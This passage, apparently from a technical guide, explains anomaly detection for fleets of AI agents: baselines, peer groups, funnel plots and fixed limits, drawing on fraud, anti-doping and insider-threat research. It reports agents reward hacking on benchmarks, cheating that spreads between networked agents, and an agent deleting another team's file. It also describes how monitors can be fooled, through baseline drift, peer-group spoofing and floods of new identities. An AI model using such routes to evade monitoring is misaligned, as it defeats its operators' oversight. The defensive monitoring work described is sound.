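An agent's work changes for good reasons, so its baseline gradually goes out of date. AWS warns that if a baseline is frozen at deployment, every day will eventually look abnormal against it. If Agent A took on new duties that raised its normal level from 6 to 10, it would score about 4 against the old baseline every day. AWS therefore recommends weekly rolling windows for agents whose developers are still changing them, and monthly or longer windows for stable ones.

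In the guidance, "weekly" could mean how much data the window holds or how often the monitor recalculates the baseline. A window of only seven daily values gives a poor estimate of normal variation. Its standard deviation is typically off by nearly 30%, compared with about 13% for 30 values. A one-week window also contains only one Monday, so it can't show how much Mondays vary. Recalculating every week from a month of data would avoid both problems.

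AWS also recommends choosing measures to suit each agent. Its *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outbound emails and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commands and code commits for a coding agent, and queries and table joins for a data-analysis agent. According to AWS, these agents' normal patterns differ so much that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections.

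Automatic updates can make the monitor treat a problem as normal. Suppose Agent A jumps from 6 to 12 writes per 100 tasks and stays there, and the monitor adds every day to a 30-day window. The first day scores 6. Adding that day to the window raises the average and the standard deviation, so the second day scores about 3.9, the third 3.1 and the fourth 2.6. With an alert level of 3, the alerts stop after three days even though the problem hasn't been fixed.

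The operator can keep flagged days out of the baseline until somebody has explained them. Waiting two weeks before adding new data also gives the operator time to discover problems that raised no alert, although legitimate changes then take two weeks longer to register. A rolling baseline can still absorb slow drift, so the operator should also keep a copy of the original baseline.

### Cloned phones: profiles for each customer

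Fawcett and Provost tested customer-specific baselines on mobile phone fraud, a real problem with known costs. In the 1990s, mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted, so criminals could copy the numbers into another phone and make calls that the network billed to the original customer. The customer's legitimate calls continued, so the fraud appeared as extra activity on a normal account. A hijacked agent that keeps doing its usual work would produce similar data.

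Their system, DC-1, first looked for general signs of fraud by comparing fraudulent and legitimate calls within each of 879 accounts, which together had made over 500,000 calls. It had to compare calls within accounts because the same call can be normal for one customer and suspicious for another. Fawcett and Provost give the example of a phone company with half its customers in New York and half in Los Angeles. Criminals use each cloned phone in the city where the customer doesn't live. If the company pooled all the calls, the city of a call would not help it detect fraud, although it is a strong clue for any individual customer.

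This search produced 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, such as "calls from the Bronx at night suggest fraud". DC-1 selected 99 rules that together covered the accounts and turned each into two monitors. One checked whether the number of matching calls that day exceeded the customer's previous maximum. The other calculated a z-score for the minutes spent on such calls. If a customer normally spent 5 minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2, 15 minutes scored (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5. Below-average use scored zero. DC-1 kept the 11 most useful of the 198 monitors, learned a weight for each, and raised an alarm when the weighted total was high enough.

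Fawcett and Provost then tested several detectors on sets of 5,000 account-days, in which one day in five contained fraud. They counted each false alarm as costing $5 of an analyst's time and missed fraud as costing 40 cents per minute of calls. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Detector | Best accuracy | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossibly fast journeys | 82% | $17,578 |
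| Rules learned from all customers' calls pooled (two versions) | 88% | $8,611 and $8,686 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | 89% | $7,940 |
| Total usage compared with the customer's own average | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-designed methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the hand-designed methods combined | 92% | $5,078 |

DC-1 cost 70% less than raising no alarms and about 37% less than the rules learned from pooled calls. Even a simple z-score for total usage did fairly well. The checks for overlapping calls and impossible journeys applied the same rule to everyone. They were usually right when they triggered, but they missed many days with fraud.

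The study does not directly compare personal limits with one usage limit for all customers, because even the rules learned from pooled calls were used with a profile for each customer. The higher cost of those rules mostly reflects the context lost when DC-1's designers learned them. Barman and colleagues made the direct comparison on 350 computers. When each computer had its own 99th-percentile limit, the company's security staff would have received 892 false alarms a week, against 1,594 with one shared limit. But personal limits did not catch more on every machine. When the researchers added traffic from a computer infected with the Storm malware, personal limits detected between 30% and 70% of it on most machines, while the shared limit detected around 50% on most.

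### When an agent's own history misleads

An own-history baseline can't reveal a problem that was there from the start. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a new agent send a copy of every email to an outside address from its first day, so that it makes 12 writes per 100 tasks instead of 6. The baseline has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and the agent's daily z-scores stay around zero until somebody removes the instruction, when they drop to about −3. A monitor that flags only increases, as DC-1's did, would miss that drop too. A rate of 12 would also look normal in a fleet that averages 10, so the operator would need to compare the agent with others in the same job or check its emails' recipients against a permitted list.

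Too little history has the opposite effect and makes ordinary days look extreme. If an agent's daily readings follow a normal distribution and the operator knows their true mean and standard deviation, about 1 ordinary day in 740 will score above 3. If the operator estimates both from only five days of history, this rises to about 1 in 38, and with 30 days it is about 1 in 320. The result is a cluster of alerts soon after launch that thins out as history accumulates, even though the agent's work hasn't changed. Skyhigh Security's *Threat Threshold Types* describes a common workaround for human users, applying organisation-wide limits until the product has learned the individual's habits, which typically takes four weeks.

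A mismatch in sample sizes can cause the same kind of false alarm even with a longer history. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution and measured how far their reasoning had moved from an approved baseline. When the authors set the alert level by comparing two halves of the baseline data, the monitor flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. Small samples differ more by chance than large ones, so the alert level has to come from samples of the size the monitor will use. When the authors drew repeated random samples of that size from the baseline, the false flags disappeared.

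Language-model agents also vary when nothing around them has changed. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents identical questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in every 10 runs. An operator whose baseline consists of exact sequences will therefore keep seeing new ones on routine tasks, with no starting date or common cause. If the operator widens the limits to stop the resulting alerts, real changes become harder to detect.

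Some features of an agent's behavior vary much less between runs than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the tools' arguments. Fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more or less consistent, but tool sequences probably still make a better baseline than exact wording.

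Yagubyan found that differences in call arguments had no significant effect on whether the agent completed its task. These differences can still matter for security, so the operator should keep arguments in the baseline but reduce noise by recording whether a recipient is new instead of comparing the exact text of each call.

The baseline can include how much an agent's behaviour normally varies. If 6 of Agent A's 600 daily tasks normally follow an unfamiliar sequence, that count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the monitor can alert at 14 or more instead of at every new sequence. A rise may be a sign of errors as well as misuse. In Mehta's tests, agents answered 82–87% of questions correctly when their runs followed at most two different paths, but only 41–65% when there were four or more. Low variation doesn't prove good behaviour, though, because an agent can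 also fail in the same way every time, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes.

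## Setting fleet thresholds, peer groups and fixed limits

An agent that has misbehaved since its first day looks normal when compared with its own history. To catch it, the operator needs to compare it with the rest of the fleet, a group of similar agents, or a written limit.

### Setting a threshold from the fleet's readings

To set a fleet threshold, the operator collects every agent's daily readings over an ordinary month. The operator can then set the threshold three standard deviations above the average reading, which in the invented fleet is 22.4 outbound writes per 100 tasks. The operator can use a percentile instead. A month of daily readings from 1,000 agents contains 30,000 values, so a limit at the 99.9th percentile would have produced 30 alerts that month, an average of one a day.

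Extreme readings can raise the threshold enough to hide other problems. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents were stuck in a loop and scored 100 all month. The fleet's average would rise only to 10.9, but its standard deviation would more than double to almost 10, and the threshold would rise from 22.4 to about 40. An agent that leaked files at a rate of 35 would raise no alert. A few extreme values barely change the median or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the readings). In a normal distribution the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so the operator can use the median in place of the average, and the interquartile range divided by 1.35 in place of the standard deviation. With the looping agents still in the data, this gives a threshold of 22.6.

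### Funnel plots for agents with few tasks

A rate measured over 20 tasks is less reliable than one measured over 600, but a single threshold applies equally to both. The table shows how often an agent would cross the threshold of 22.4 writes per 100 tasks by chance if its true rate were the fleet average of 10.

| Tasks in the day | Writes needed to cross 22.4 per 100 | How often this happens by chance |
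|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 day in 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 day in 19 |
| 50 | 12 | 1 day in 180 |
| 600 | 135 | Practically never |

A daily list of the ten highest rates has the same flaw, because low-volume agents will tend to fill it. Hospital statisticians ran into this problem with league tables. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for comparing hospitals, warns against simple rankings because hospitals differ in their size, services and patients.

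The remedy is a funnel plot, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter set out in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005). Each hospital, or here each agent, is a point. The horizontal axis shows its volume of work and the vertical axis its rate. The limits are far apart on the left, where volumes are small, and close in towards the right, which gives the plot its funnel shape. For writes per 100 tasks, the limits are:

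limits = fleet rate ± 3 × √(100 × fleet rate ÷ tasks)

For an agent with 50 tasks, the square root is √(1,000 ÷ 50) = 4.47, so the upper limit is 10 + 13.4 = 23.4. The lower limit would be negative, so it becomes zero. For an agent with 5,000 tasks, the square root is 0.45, and the limits are 8.7 and 11.3.

These limits allow only for chance differences between readings, as if every agent had the same true rate. In the invented fleet, the agents' usual levels also differ, with a standard deviation of 4. If all 1,000 agents handled 5,000 tasks a day, about three quarters would fall outside 8.7 to 11.3 even with nothing wrong. A busy agent that scores 12 is almost certainly above the fleet average, but so are hundreds of other healthy agents.

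Hospitals also differ in ways that no correction for their patients fully removes. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes the solution that Spiegelhalter's group adopted. The limits include the extra variation between institutions, so the funnel stops narrowing at high volumes and its sides become nearly parallel. For agents, the operator adds the between-agent variance, 4² = 16, under the square root:

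limits = fleet rate ± 3 × √(100 × fleet rate ÷ tasks + 16)

| Tasks | Limits if only chance separates agents | Limits that allow for real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 23.4 | 0 to 28.0 |
| 5,000 | 8.7 to 11.3 | 0 to 22.1 |

To estimate the between-agent variance, the operator subtracts the variance that chance explains from the total. In this fleet, 17 − 1 = 16.

Wider limits prevent false alarms from agents with few tasks but also hide real problems in them. An agent with 50 tasks could double its rate from 10 to 20 and stay well inside its limit of 28. Pooling a month of its work gives 1,500 tasks and lowers the limit to 22.2, which is still too high to catch the doubling. More data won't help at that point because the fleet is too varied, so the operator has to compare the agent with others that do similar work.

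### Peer-group analysis

In 2001, the statisticians Bolton and Hand proposed peer-group analysis, a method for detecting credit card fraud. For each account, the analyst finds the accounts that behaved most like it in the past, then follows them together. If the account starts to behave differently from the others, the analyst flags it.

The monitor checks Agent C on the last day of a quarter, when each agent in the invented fleet makes about 5 more writes per 100 tasks than usual. For each other agent, it squares the difference from C on each past day and adds up the squares. The table uses only four past days to keep the arithmetic short.

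| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total squared difference from C | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 | | 9 |
| Agent D | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Agent E | 9 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Agent F | 7 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Agent G | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Agent H | 14 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 88 | 15 |

Agents D to G become C's peers, and H does not. At the end of the quarter, the four peers average 14, with a standard deviation of 0.8, while C scores 9, about six standard deviations lower. Comparing C with its own history doesn't reveal a problem, because 9 is a normal day for C. Comparing it with the whole fleet doesn't either, because C is only about 1.5 standard deviations below that day's fleet average of 15. C may be dropping work that all its peers are completing.

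Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, used the opposite case to argue for peer comparison. People spend more than usual just before Christmas, so a monitor that compares each customer only with their own history may flag the increase. If similar customers are also spending more, the increase is probably harmless.

With several measures, the monitor needs one distance that combines them. The usual choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

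distance = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y is the agent's list of readings, μ is the list of its peers' averages, and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how the peers' readings vary and move together. With a single measure, the distance is the size of the z-score. With more than one, it also accounts for correlation between the measures. Suppose emails and record edits rise and fall together among the peers, with a correlation of 0.9. An agent that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5, but one that is 1.5 above on emails and 1.5 below on edits has a distance of 6.7, even though neither reading is unusual alone.

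### Tests on payment cards and city buses

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested the method on four months of real card transactions. They chose accounts that had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. According to Hand, 4,159 accounts met these criteria, and 241 of them had fraud in the fourth month.

The researchers divided the first three months into eight periods and summarised each account's behaviour in each period by the amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely the transactions were spread over types of merchant. To find each account's peers, they rescaled these numbers so that no period dominated, then looked for the accounts with the most similar numbers. Every midnight in the fourth month, they compared each active account's last seven days with those of its 100 closest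 peers that had also been active.

Weston and colleagues then tested whether peer groups could find more than the accounts that were unusual in the whole population. They ran the same detector with every other account as the peer group, and compared the share of frauds that each version missed for a given number of flags. They reported the results as curves and did not give a single detection rate. They concluded that some accounts follow one another closely enough to reveal fraud, including fraud that does not stand out in the whole population. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from busy accounts with clean histories, which resemble long-lived agents with steady work and not agents that exist for 20 minutes.

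Even in this selected sample, some accounts had no peers that followed them well. The researchers therefore measured the quality of each peer group as the average squared distance between the account and its peers over time. An operator could calculate the same figure for each agent and use peer comparisons only for agents with a low figure. This figure should also largely determine how much weight the peers get relative to the agent's own history.

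Peers can also be compromised. If some of C's peers have the same problem as C, they pull the group's average towards C and widen its spread, so C's distance shrinks. Weston and colleagues dealt with this by checking each peer against its own peer group on the same day. They kept the 75% of peers closest to their own groups and ignored the rest when calculating the spread.

Engineers have used a similar idea to find faults in vehicles. In *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets* (2018), Rögnvaldsson and colleagues followed a fleet of city buses for almost four years without specifying in advance which faults to look for. Software on each bus built compact models of its sensor signals and sent them to a central computer. For each bus, the computer calculated the share of the fleet that was further than that bus from the group's centre. In a healthy bus, this share varies randomly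 between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.5. In a faulty bus, it stays near 0. Averaging the daily values can also reveal a bus that is only slightly odd each day. If those values are independent, a 30-day average below 0.34 is more than three standard deviations below 0.5.

The same calculation would work on an agent's daily tool mix. However, the majority is a less reliable guide to what is normal for agents than for buses, because agents that exchange messages can copy one another's behaviour.

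### Choosing the peers

An operator can group agents by role, version, tools or past behaviour, and usually starts with role. Okta's *What is UEBA (user and entity behavior analytics)?*, an explainer from an identity-management company, describes peer groups based on job roles and functions. Weston and colleagues mention an IBM system for healthcare fraud that groups providers by location and medical speciality. Roles work well because agents with the same job tend to get busy at the same time, but the labels go out of date when an agent's duties change.

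Agents of the same version share a model and instructions, so a difference between them probably comes from their work, their memory or an attack. But a fault in the version affects all of them, so comparing them with each other can't detect it. Grouping agents by tools is easy to automate from the list of permissions. It separates agents that can send payments from those that can't, but it puts an agent that emails customers all day in the same group as one that emails a weekly report.

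Grouping agents by past behaviour requires no labels and can reveal similarities that nobody wrote down. But it can't place a new agent, which has no history. It can also group agents that were already misbehaving in the same way, so that each makes the others look normal. The safest approach is probably to group agents by role first, then compare each agent with those in its role whose past behaviour and workload are most similar. Weston and colleagues also sorted accounts by number of transactions before looking for peers, because quiet accounts were unlikely to follow busy ones.

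The size of the group matters as well, because a group that is too broad hides deviations. The order-confirmation agents in the invented fleet average 21.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If one of them stops sending nearly half of its confirmations and drops to 12, it is about eight standard deviations below the group's average. Compared with the whole fleet, 12 is half a standard deviation above average.

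A peer group that is too small gives an unstable estimate of normal behavior, just as a short history does. If the monitor alerted at three standard deviations above an agent's peers, 1,000 healthy agents with 5 peers each would produce about 26 false alarms a day. With 30 peers they would produce about 3, and with 100 peers about 2. Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen peers, and an operator who adds more risks including agents that don't closely resemble the target.

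### False membership and floods of new identities

Peer comparison gives an attacker a reason to put an agent in a group where its behaviour will look normal. If Agent A, which normally makes 6 writes per 100 tasks, can register as an order-confirmation agent, it can make 20 without looking unusual. Sharif calls this peer-group spoofing. The proposed defence is a signed membership list that states the group's purpose, its members, who approved it and when the approval expires. The monitor would accept only lists signed by a recognised authority, which could also withdraw them. A signature proves who assigned the agent to the group, but not that the agent does the group's work. The operator can check the agent's work by comparing A's tasks in the work queue with those of the other members.

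An attacker can also change a group's norm by adding members. Suppose 40 agents average 6 writes per 100 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.2, so an alert set three standard deviations above the average starts at 9.6. An attacker then adds 20 agents that each make about 12 writes per 100 tasks. The group's average rises to 8 and its standard deviation to about 3.1, which moves the alert level to about 17. The new agents don't trigger an alert, and neither does any older agent that rises to 12.

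Sharif proposes an alert when one keyholder creates many identities in a short time. Operators can also have the monitor compare new agents with the group from the start, but leave their readings out of the group's average and spread until the agents have worked for a month or somebody has reviewed them. This delay also helps when there is no attacker, because many companies start extra copies of an agent when demand rises, and a few hundred new copies can shift the group's norm in an afternoon.

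### Fixed limits

None of these comparisons catches an agent that does something forbidden if it has always done so and its peers do the same. Sharif concedes that the proposed framework cannot detect a harmful agent that always stays within its baseline. If a developer sets up 40 refund agents to send customers' card numbers to an outside analytics company, each agent will look normal compared with its own history, its peers and the fleet, and only a rule against sending card numbers outside the company will reveal the problem.

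An agent's normal behaviour can be far from acceptable, as cheating rates show. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

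Suppose two companies run 100 such tests on each of their agents, one using only Astra and the other only Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each sets its alert three standard deviations above its own fleet's average, the Astra company will investigate any agent that cheats in more than about 3.5% of runs, while the Gemini company will investigate only those that cheat in more than 77%. At the Gemini company, an agent that cheated in 60% of runs would be slightly better than average, and one that never cheated would be the most abnormal in the fleet. A rule against cheating would flag the same conduct at both companies.

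The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't predict how often the same models would cheat in ordinary office work. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that imprecision to explain.

A fleet's behaviour can also worsen without any change of model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If an operator recalculated the norm from such a network after cheating had spread, the new norm would include the cheating.

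Fixed limits can ban some actions outright, such as payments to an account that is not on an approved list. They can also set a ceiling, such as 30 writes per 100 tasks, or require a particular order, such as approval before payment. Each limit should be based on what the agent's job permits and how much harm the company could tolerate, so that it doesn't change when behaviour changes. A gateway can enforce many of these limits before the action happens, because it doesn't have to wait for a day's readings.

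A ceiling can miss a large increase by an agent that normally stays well below it. With a ceiling of 30, Agent A could increase its writes almost fivefold without an alert. For agents with few tasks, a limit on the number of writes works better than a limit on the rate.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they cover only what somebody foresaw. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A ban on deletion would have made the task impossible, and a more precise rule would have required somebody to anticipate this case.

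An operator can reduce the need for foresight by listing what is allowed and forbidding everything else. This covers new kinds of misconduct, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody listed, a serious drawback for agents that companies deploy because they can improvise. Another option is to write the limit in general terms. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model in one of its evaluations goes outside the stated scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. "Outside the scope" can include actions the rule's author never imagined, but a person or a model then has to judge each case. AISI uses a language model to read the full record of each run, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

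## Weighing an agent's own history against its fleet

Most unusual readings break no fixed limit. For those, comparing an agent with its own history can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the fleet, as it did for Agents A and B. Which comparison the operator should trust depends mainly on how much each agent varies from day to day and how much the agents' usual levels differ.

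### The index of individuality

Medical laboratories face the same choice, because they can compare a patient's result either with the range for healthy people or with the patient's earlier results. In 1974 the statistician Eugene Harris introduced the *index of individuality* to help with this. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) gives the formula:

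index = √(analytical variation² + within-person variation²) ÷ between-person variation

Analytical variation is the imprecision of the laboratory's measurement. A gateway with complete logs counts an agent's writes exactly, so analytical variation is zero and the index is the within-agent standard deviation divided by the between-agent standard deviation. In the invented fleet, the index is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

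By custom, a population range is considered of little use for a test whose index is below 0.6 and more useful for one above 1.4, though its usefulness changes gradually around both cut-offs. One person's normal results fill a share of the population's range equal to index ÷ √(1 + index²). At 0.6 that share is about half, so a result can be far outside a person's own range and still be within the population's. At 1.4 it is about four fifths, and the two ranges nearly coincide. In the invented fleet the share is only a quarter, which is why the fleet threshold is of so little use for judging Agent A.

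Operators who borrow these cut-offs should check which variation is the numerator in the ratio. According to *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, vets now divide between-animal variation by within-animal variation, so their cut-offs are 1.67 and 0.7, and a high number means individuals differ a lot from one another.

Westgard QC's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* gives a real example of each extreme. Creatinine, a waste product of muscle, stays fairly steady in each person but differs considerably between people. Iron varies widely within each person but much less between people's averages. In four healthy people tested on six days, one person's iron ranged from 8 to 22 micromoles per litre and another's from 9 to 27, while the four averages ranged only from about 15 to 20. Differences that small could easily arise by chance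 if all four people had the same usual level.

### A fleet whose agents resemble one another

Suppose a second company runs 1,000 research agents that all take jobs from one queue. Their usual levels also average 10 outbound writes per 100 tasks, but the between-agent standard deviation is 1 and the within-agent standard deviation is 4, because jobs on some days need many emails. The index is 4.

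The combined spread is the same as in the original fleet, so the fleet threshold is again 22.4. A typical research agent's own limit is 10 + 3 × 4 = 22, and about 95% of the agents have limits between 20 and 24. Months of history would therefore change most agents' limits by no more than a couple of writes. In the original fleet, by contrast, Agent A's own limit is 9 and Agent B's is 25.

*The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* objects that the index does not affect how many people a population limit flags, as long as the change is the same size and the laboratory takes one sample. The same is true of the two fleets. In either one, a randomly chosen agent that starts making 6 extra writes per 100 tasks has about a 6% chance of crossing the limit of 22.4 that day.

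The index matters when the operator waits for a second reading. In the original fleet, more than half of the healthy agents that cross the threshold one day will cross it again the next, because most of them are agents like B, whose usual levels are high. In the research fleet, only about 1 in 400 will, but waiting for a second reading in that fleet also misses over 90% of the real increases that the first reading caught.

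The index also shows whether own-history baselines are worth building. If each agent were compared with its own history, the same 6 extra writes would almost always trigger an alert in the original fleet, but only about 7% of the time in the research fleet.

To estimate the index, the operator first averages the agents' individual variances to get the within-agent variance. The operator then divides this by the number of days and subtracts the result from the variance of the agents' averages to get the between-agent variance. The subtraction matters when the history is short. After five days, the research agents' averages would have a variance of 1 + 16 ÷ 5 = 4.2, and without the subtraction, the index would be about 2 instead of 4.

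Each measure and each group of agents has its own index. On any one day, the order-confirmation agents' readings have a standard deviation of about 1.2. If each agent's own readings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their usual levels is only √(1.2² − 1²) = 0.66, and the index within the group is 1.5. So agent B's peers are a good guide to what is normal for B, even though the whole fleet is not.

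### Moving from the fleet's average to the agent's own

An operator doesn't have to rely on one comparison alone. After *n* days there are two estimates of an agent's usual level. The fleet's average is one, and its error variance is the between-agent variance, since a new agent could belong anywhere in the fleet. The agent's own average is the other, and its error variance is the within-agent variance divided by *n*. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its error variance gives the combination with the smallest expected error:

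weight on own data = n ÷ (n + within-agent variance ÷ between-agent variance)

expected level = weight × own average + (1 − weight) × fleet average

In the original fleet, the ratio of variances is 1 ÷ 16, so one day of an agent's own data gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1.0625, or 94%. In the research fleet, the ratio is 16, so one day gets only 6%. The agent's own data there get half the weight after 16 days and 90% after 144.

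The alert band also has to allow for uncertainty about the agent's usual level, which shrinks as data accumulate:

band = expected level ± 3 × √(within-agent variance + 1 ÷ (1 ÷ between-agent variance + n ÷ within-agent variance))

The table follows a new agent in each fleet whose readings average one between-agent standard deviation below the fleet's average, which is 6 in the original fleet and 9 in the research fleet.

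| Days of own data | Original fleet: weight on own data | Original fleet: upper alert level | Research fleet: weight on own data | Research fleet: upper alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 22.4 |
| 1 | 94% | 10.4 | 6% | 22.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 9.3 | 24% | 22.0 |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 9.1 | 50% | 21.7 |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 9.1 | 65% | 21.5 |

If the new agent in the original fleet jumped to 12 on its second day, it would trigger an alert. A baseline built only from its own history would not yet have enough data to estimate a standard deviation. The weighted estimate also avoids the burst of false alarms that follows a launch, because the band starts wide and narrows only as evidence accumulates.

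It still can't catch an agent that misbehaves from its first day. A new agent that made 12 writes instead of 6 would pass under the initial limit of 22.4, and by the next day its upper limit would be about 16. A better starting point is the average and spread for the agent's role. If agents in that role average 6 writes with a standard deviation of 1.2, the first day's limit is 9.6, and the 12 writes exceed it. The security company Securonix applies the same idea to human users, and says in *Detecting Anomalies In Windows Authentications Using an Hierarchical Bayesian Framework* that peer groups shorten the time before its monitor can start to alert.

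The formula assumes that all agents vary by the same amount from day to day, but agents with less work vary more. An agent that averages 6 writes per 100 tasks but handles only 150 tasks a day has a standard deviation of about 2 writes per 100 tasks, so limits that assume a standard deviation of 1 would trigger on about 7% of its ordinary days.

Roshan, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* by estimating each person's variation separately. They simulated patients and shifted the last reading of some of them by three of that patient's own standard deviations. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Fixed population limits scored 0.88 and the full adaptive method scored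 0.98, but the gap nearly disappeared when people varied more from day to day than they differed from one another.

The real data included a runner whose results for a marker of physical stress were all outside the population range, except at the 16th test. Most of the runner's results were within the adaptive range, but the 16th was a sharp drop that fell outside it.

An adaptive range can also include readings that are bad for the patient. For one person with diabetes, 288 of 2,029 blood sugar readings fell outside the clinical range, but 178 of those fell within the adaptive range. High blood sugar can do harm even in someone who always has it, so doctors still need the clinical range, just as an operator still needs fixed limits.

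### The Athlete Biological Passport

Sports authorities have used a system of this kind since 2008 to look for the effects of doping in athletes' blood. In the mid-1990s, some federations suspended any athlete whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, exceeded a single limit. A limit on the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone had already caused trouble because some people's ratios were naturally high, as Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) recount in *The Athlete Biological Passport*.

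Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues set out the statistical approach behind the athlete biological passport in *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (2007). An athlete's first limits are based entirely on other people's data. Each test then moves the limits towards the athlete's own values, while the false-positive rate stays the same regardless of the number of tests. In the passport of one elite cyclist who was later convicted of doping, the haemoglobin limits narrowed from 124–172 grams per litre to 121–150 over nine tests. According to *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a review of the method, the software flags a change when it calculates at least a 99% probability that the change is suspicious, and a panel of experts examines abnormal profiles.

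In *Bayesian detection of abnormal hematological values to introduce a no-start rule* (2007), Robinson, Sottas and colleagues measured the benefit using 178 blood samples from volunteers who had taken erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises haemoglobin. To copy real doping, they cut the doses when a volunteer's blood became too thick.

| Measure | False-positive rate | Samples caught by the population limit | Samples caught by the adaptive limit |
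|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 1 in 1,000 | 3 (2%) | 33 (19%) |
| Haemoglobin | 1 in 100 | 18 (10%) | 59 (33%) |
| Score from seven blood measures | 1 in 1,000 | 55 (31%) | 102 (57%) |
| Score from seven blood measures | 1 in 100 | 78 (44%) | 119 (67%) |

At the stricter setting, the adaptive limit for haemoglobin caught eleven times as many samples as the population limit. Adding more measures increased the population limit's detections even more, from 3 samples to 55. An operator that monitors only one count per agent might therefore gain more from adding a second and third measure than from setting individual limits. In 1,039 samples from undoped people, the adaptive haemoglobin limit wrongly flagged only 2 at the stricter setting and 11 at the looser one.

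A whole profile reveals more than a single sample. In *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, two evaluators judged 47 passports from an EPO trial, and each rated 91% of the treated cyclists' passports as positive or suspicious. One evaluator wrongly suspected a cyclist who had taken a placebo, and the other wrongly suspected none.

Training in the mountains raises haemoglobin, so altitude complicates the passport as workload complicates agent monitoring. When Robinson and colleagues included altitude for one athlete, the limit for a test at over 2,000 metres rose from 175 to 189, which made a false positive less likely, and the athlete's final limit fell from 182 to 171. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* credits the passport with identifying more than 180 rule violations but lists such factors among its main limitations.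 According to *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*, the passport also lacks sensitivity to very small repeated doses of EPO, which are comparable to slow drift in an agent.

The comparison with agents is limited because Sottas and colleagues rely on the human body staying much the same for generations, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model overnight.

### Evidence from insider-threat detection

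Employees who steal or sabotage data are a closer parallel to misbehaving agents, because both have legitimate access and do mostly ordinary work. But companies rarely share logs of real cases. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive, public dataset of real activity, so many researchers use synthetic data from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University. One version simulates 1,000 employees over 502 days. *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) reports that 70 of the employees act maliciously and that those actions make up 0.03% of the data. Cain and Beadles (2026) still used this version to test their detector.

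Yuan, Choo and colleagues combined both kinds of comparison in *Time-Window Based Group-Behavior Supported Method for Accurate Detection of Anomalous Users*. Their system calculates how far each user's daily activity departs from that user's recent past, and pairs these figures with the group's averages. A neural network trained to reconstruct normal combinations of the two then scores each user by its reconstruction error. A burst of activity therefore looks less suspicious when the whole group is busy. On synthetic data with 4 abnormal users among 929, the AUC was 99.99%.

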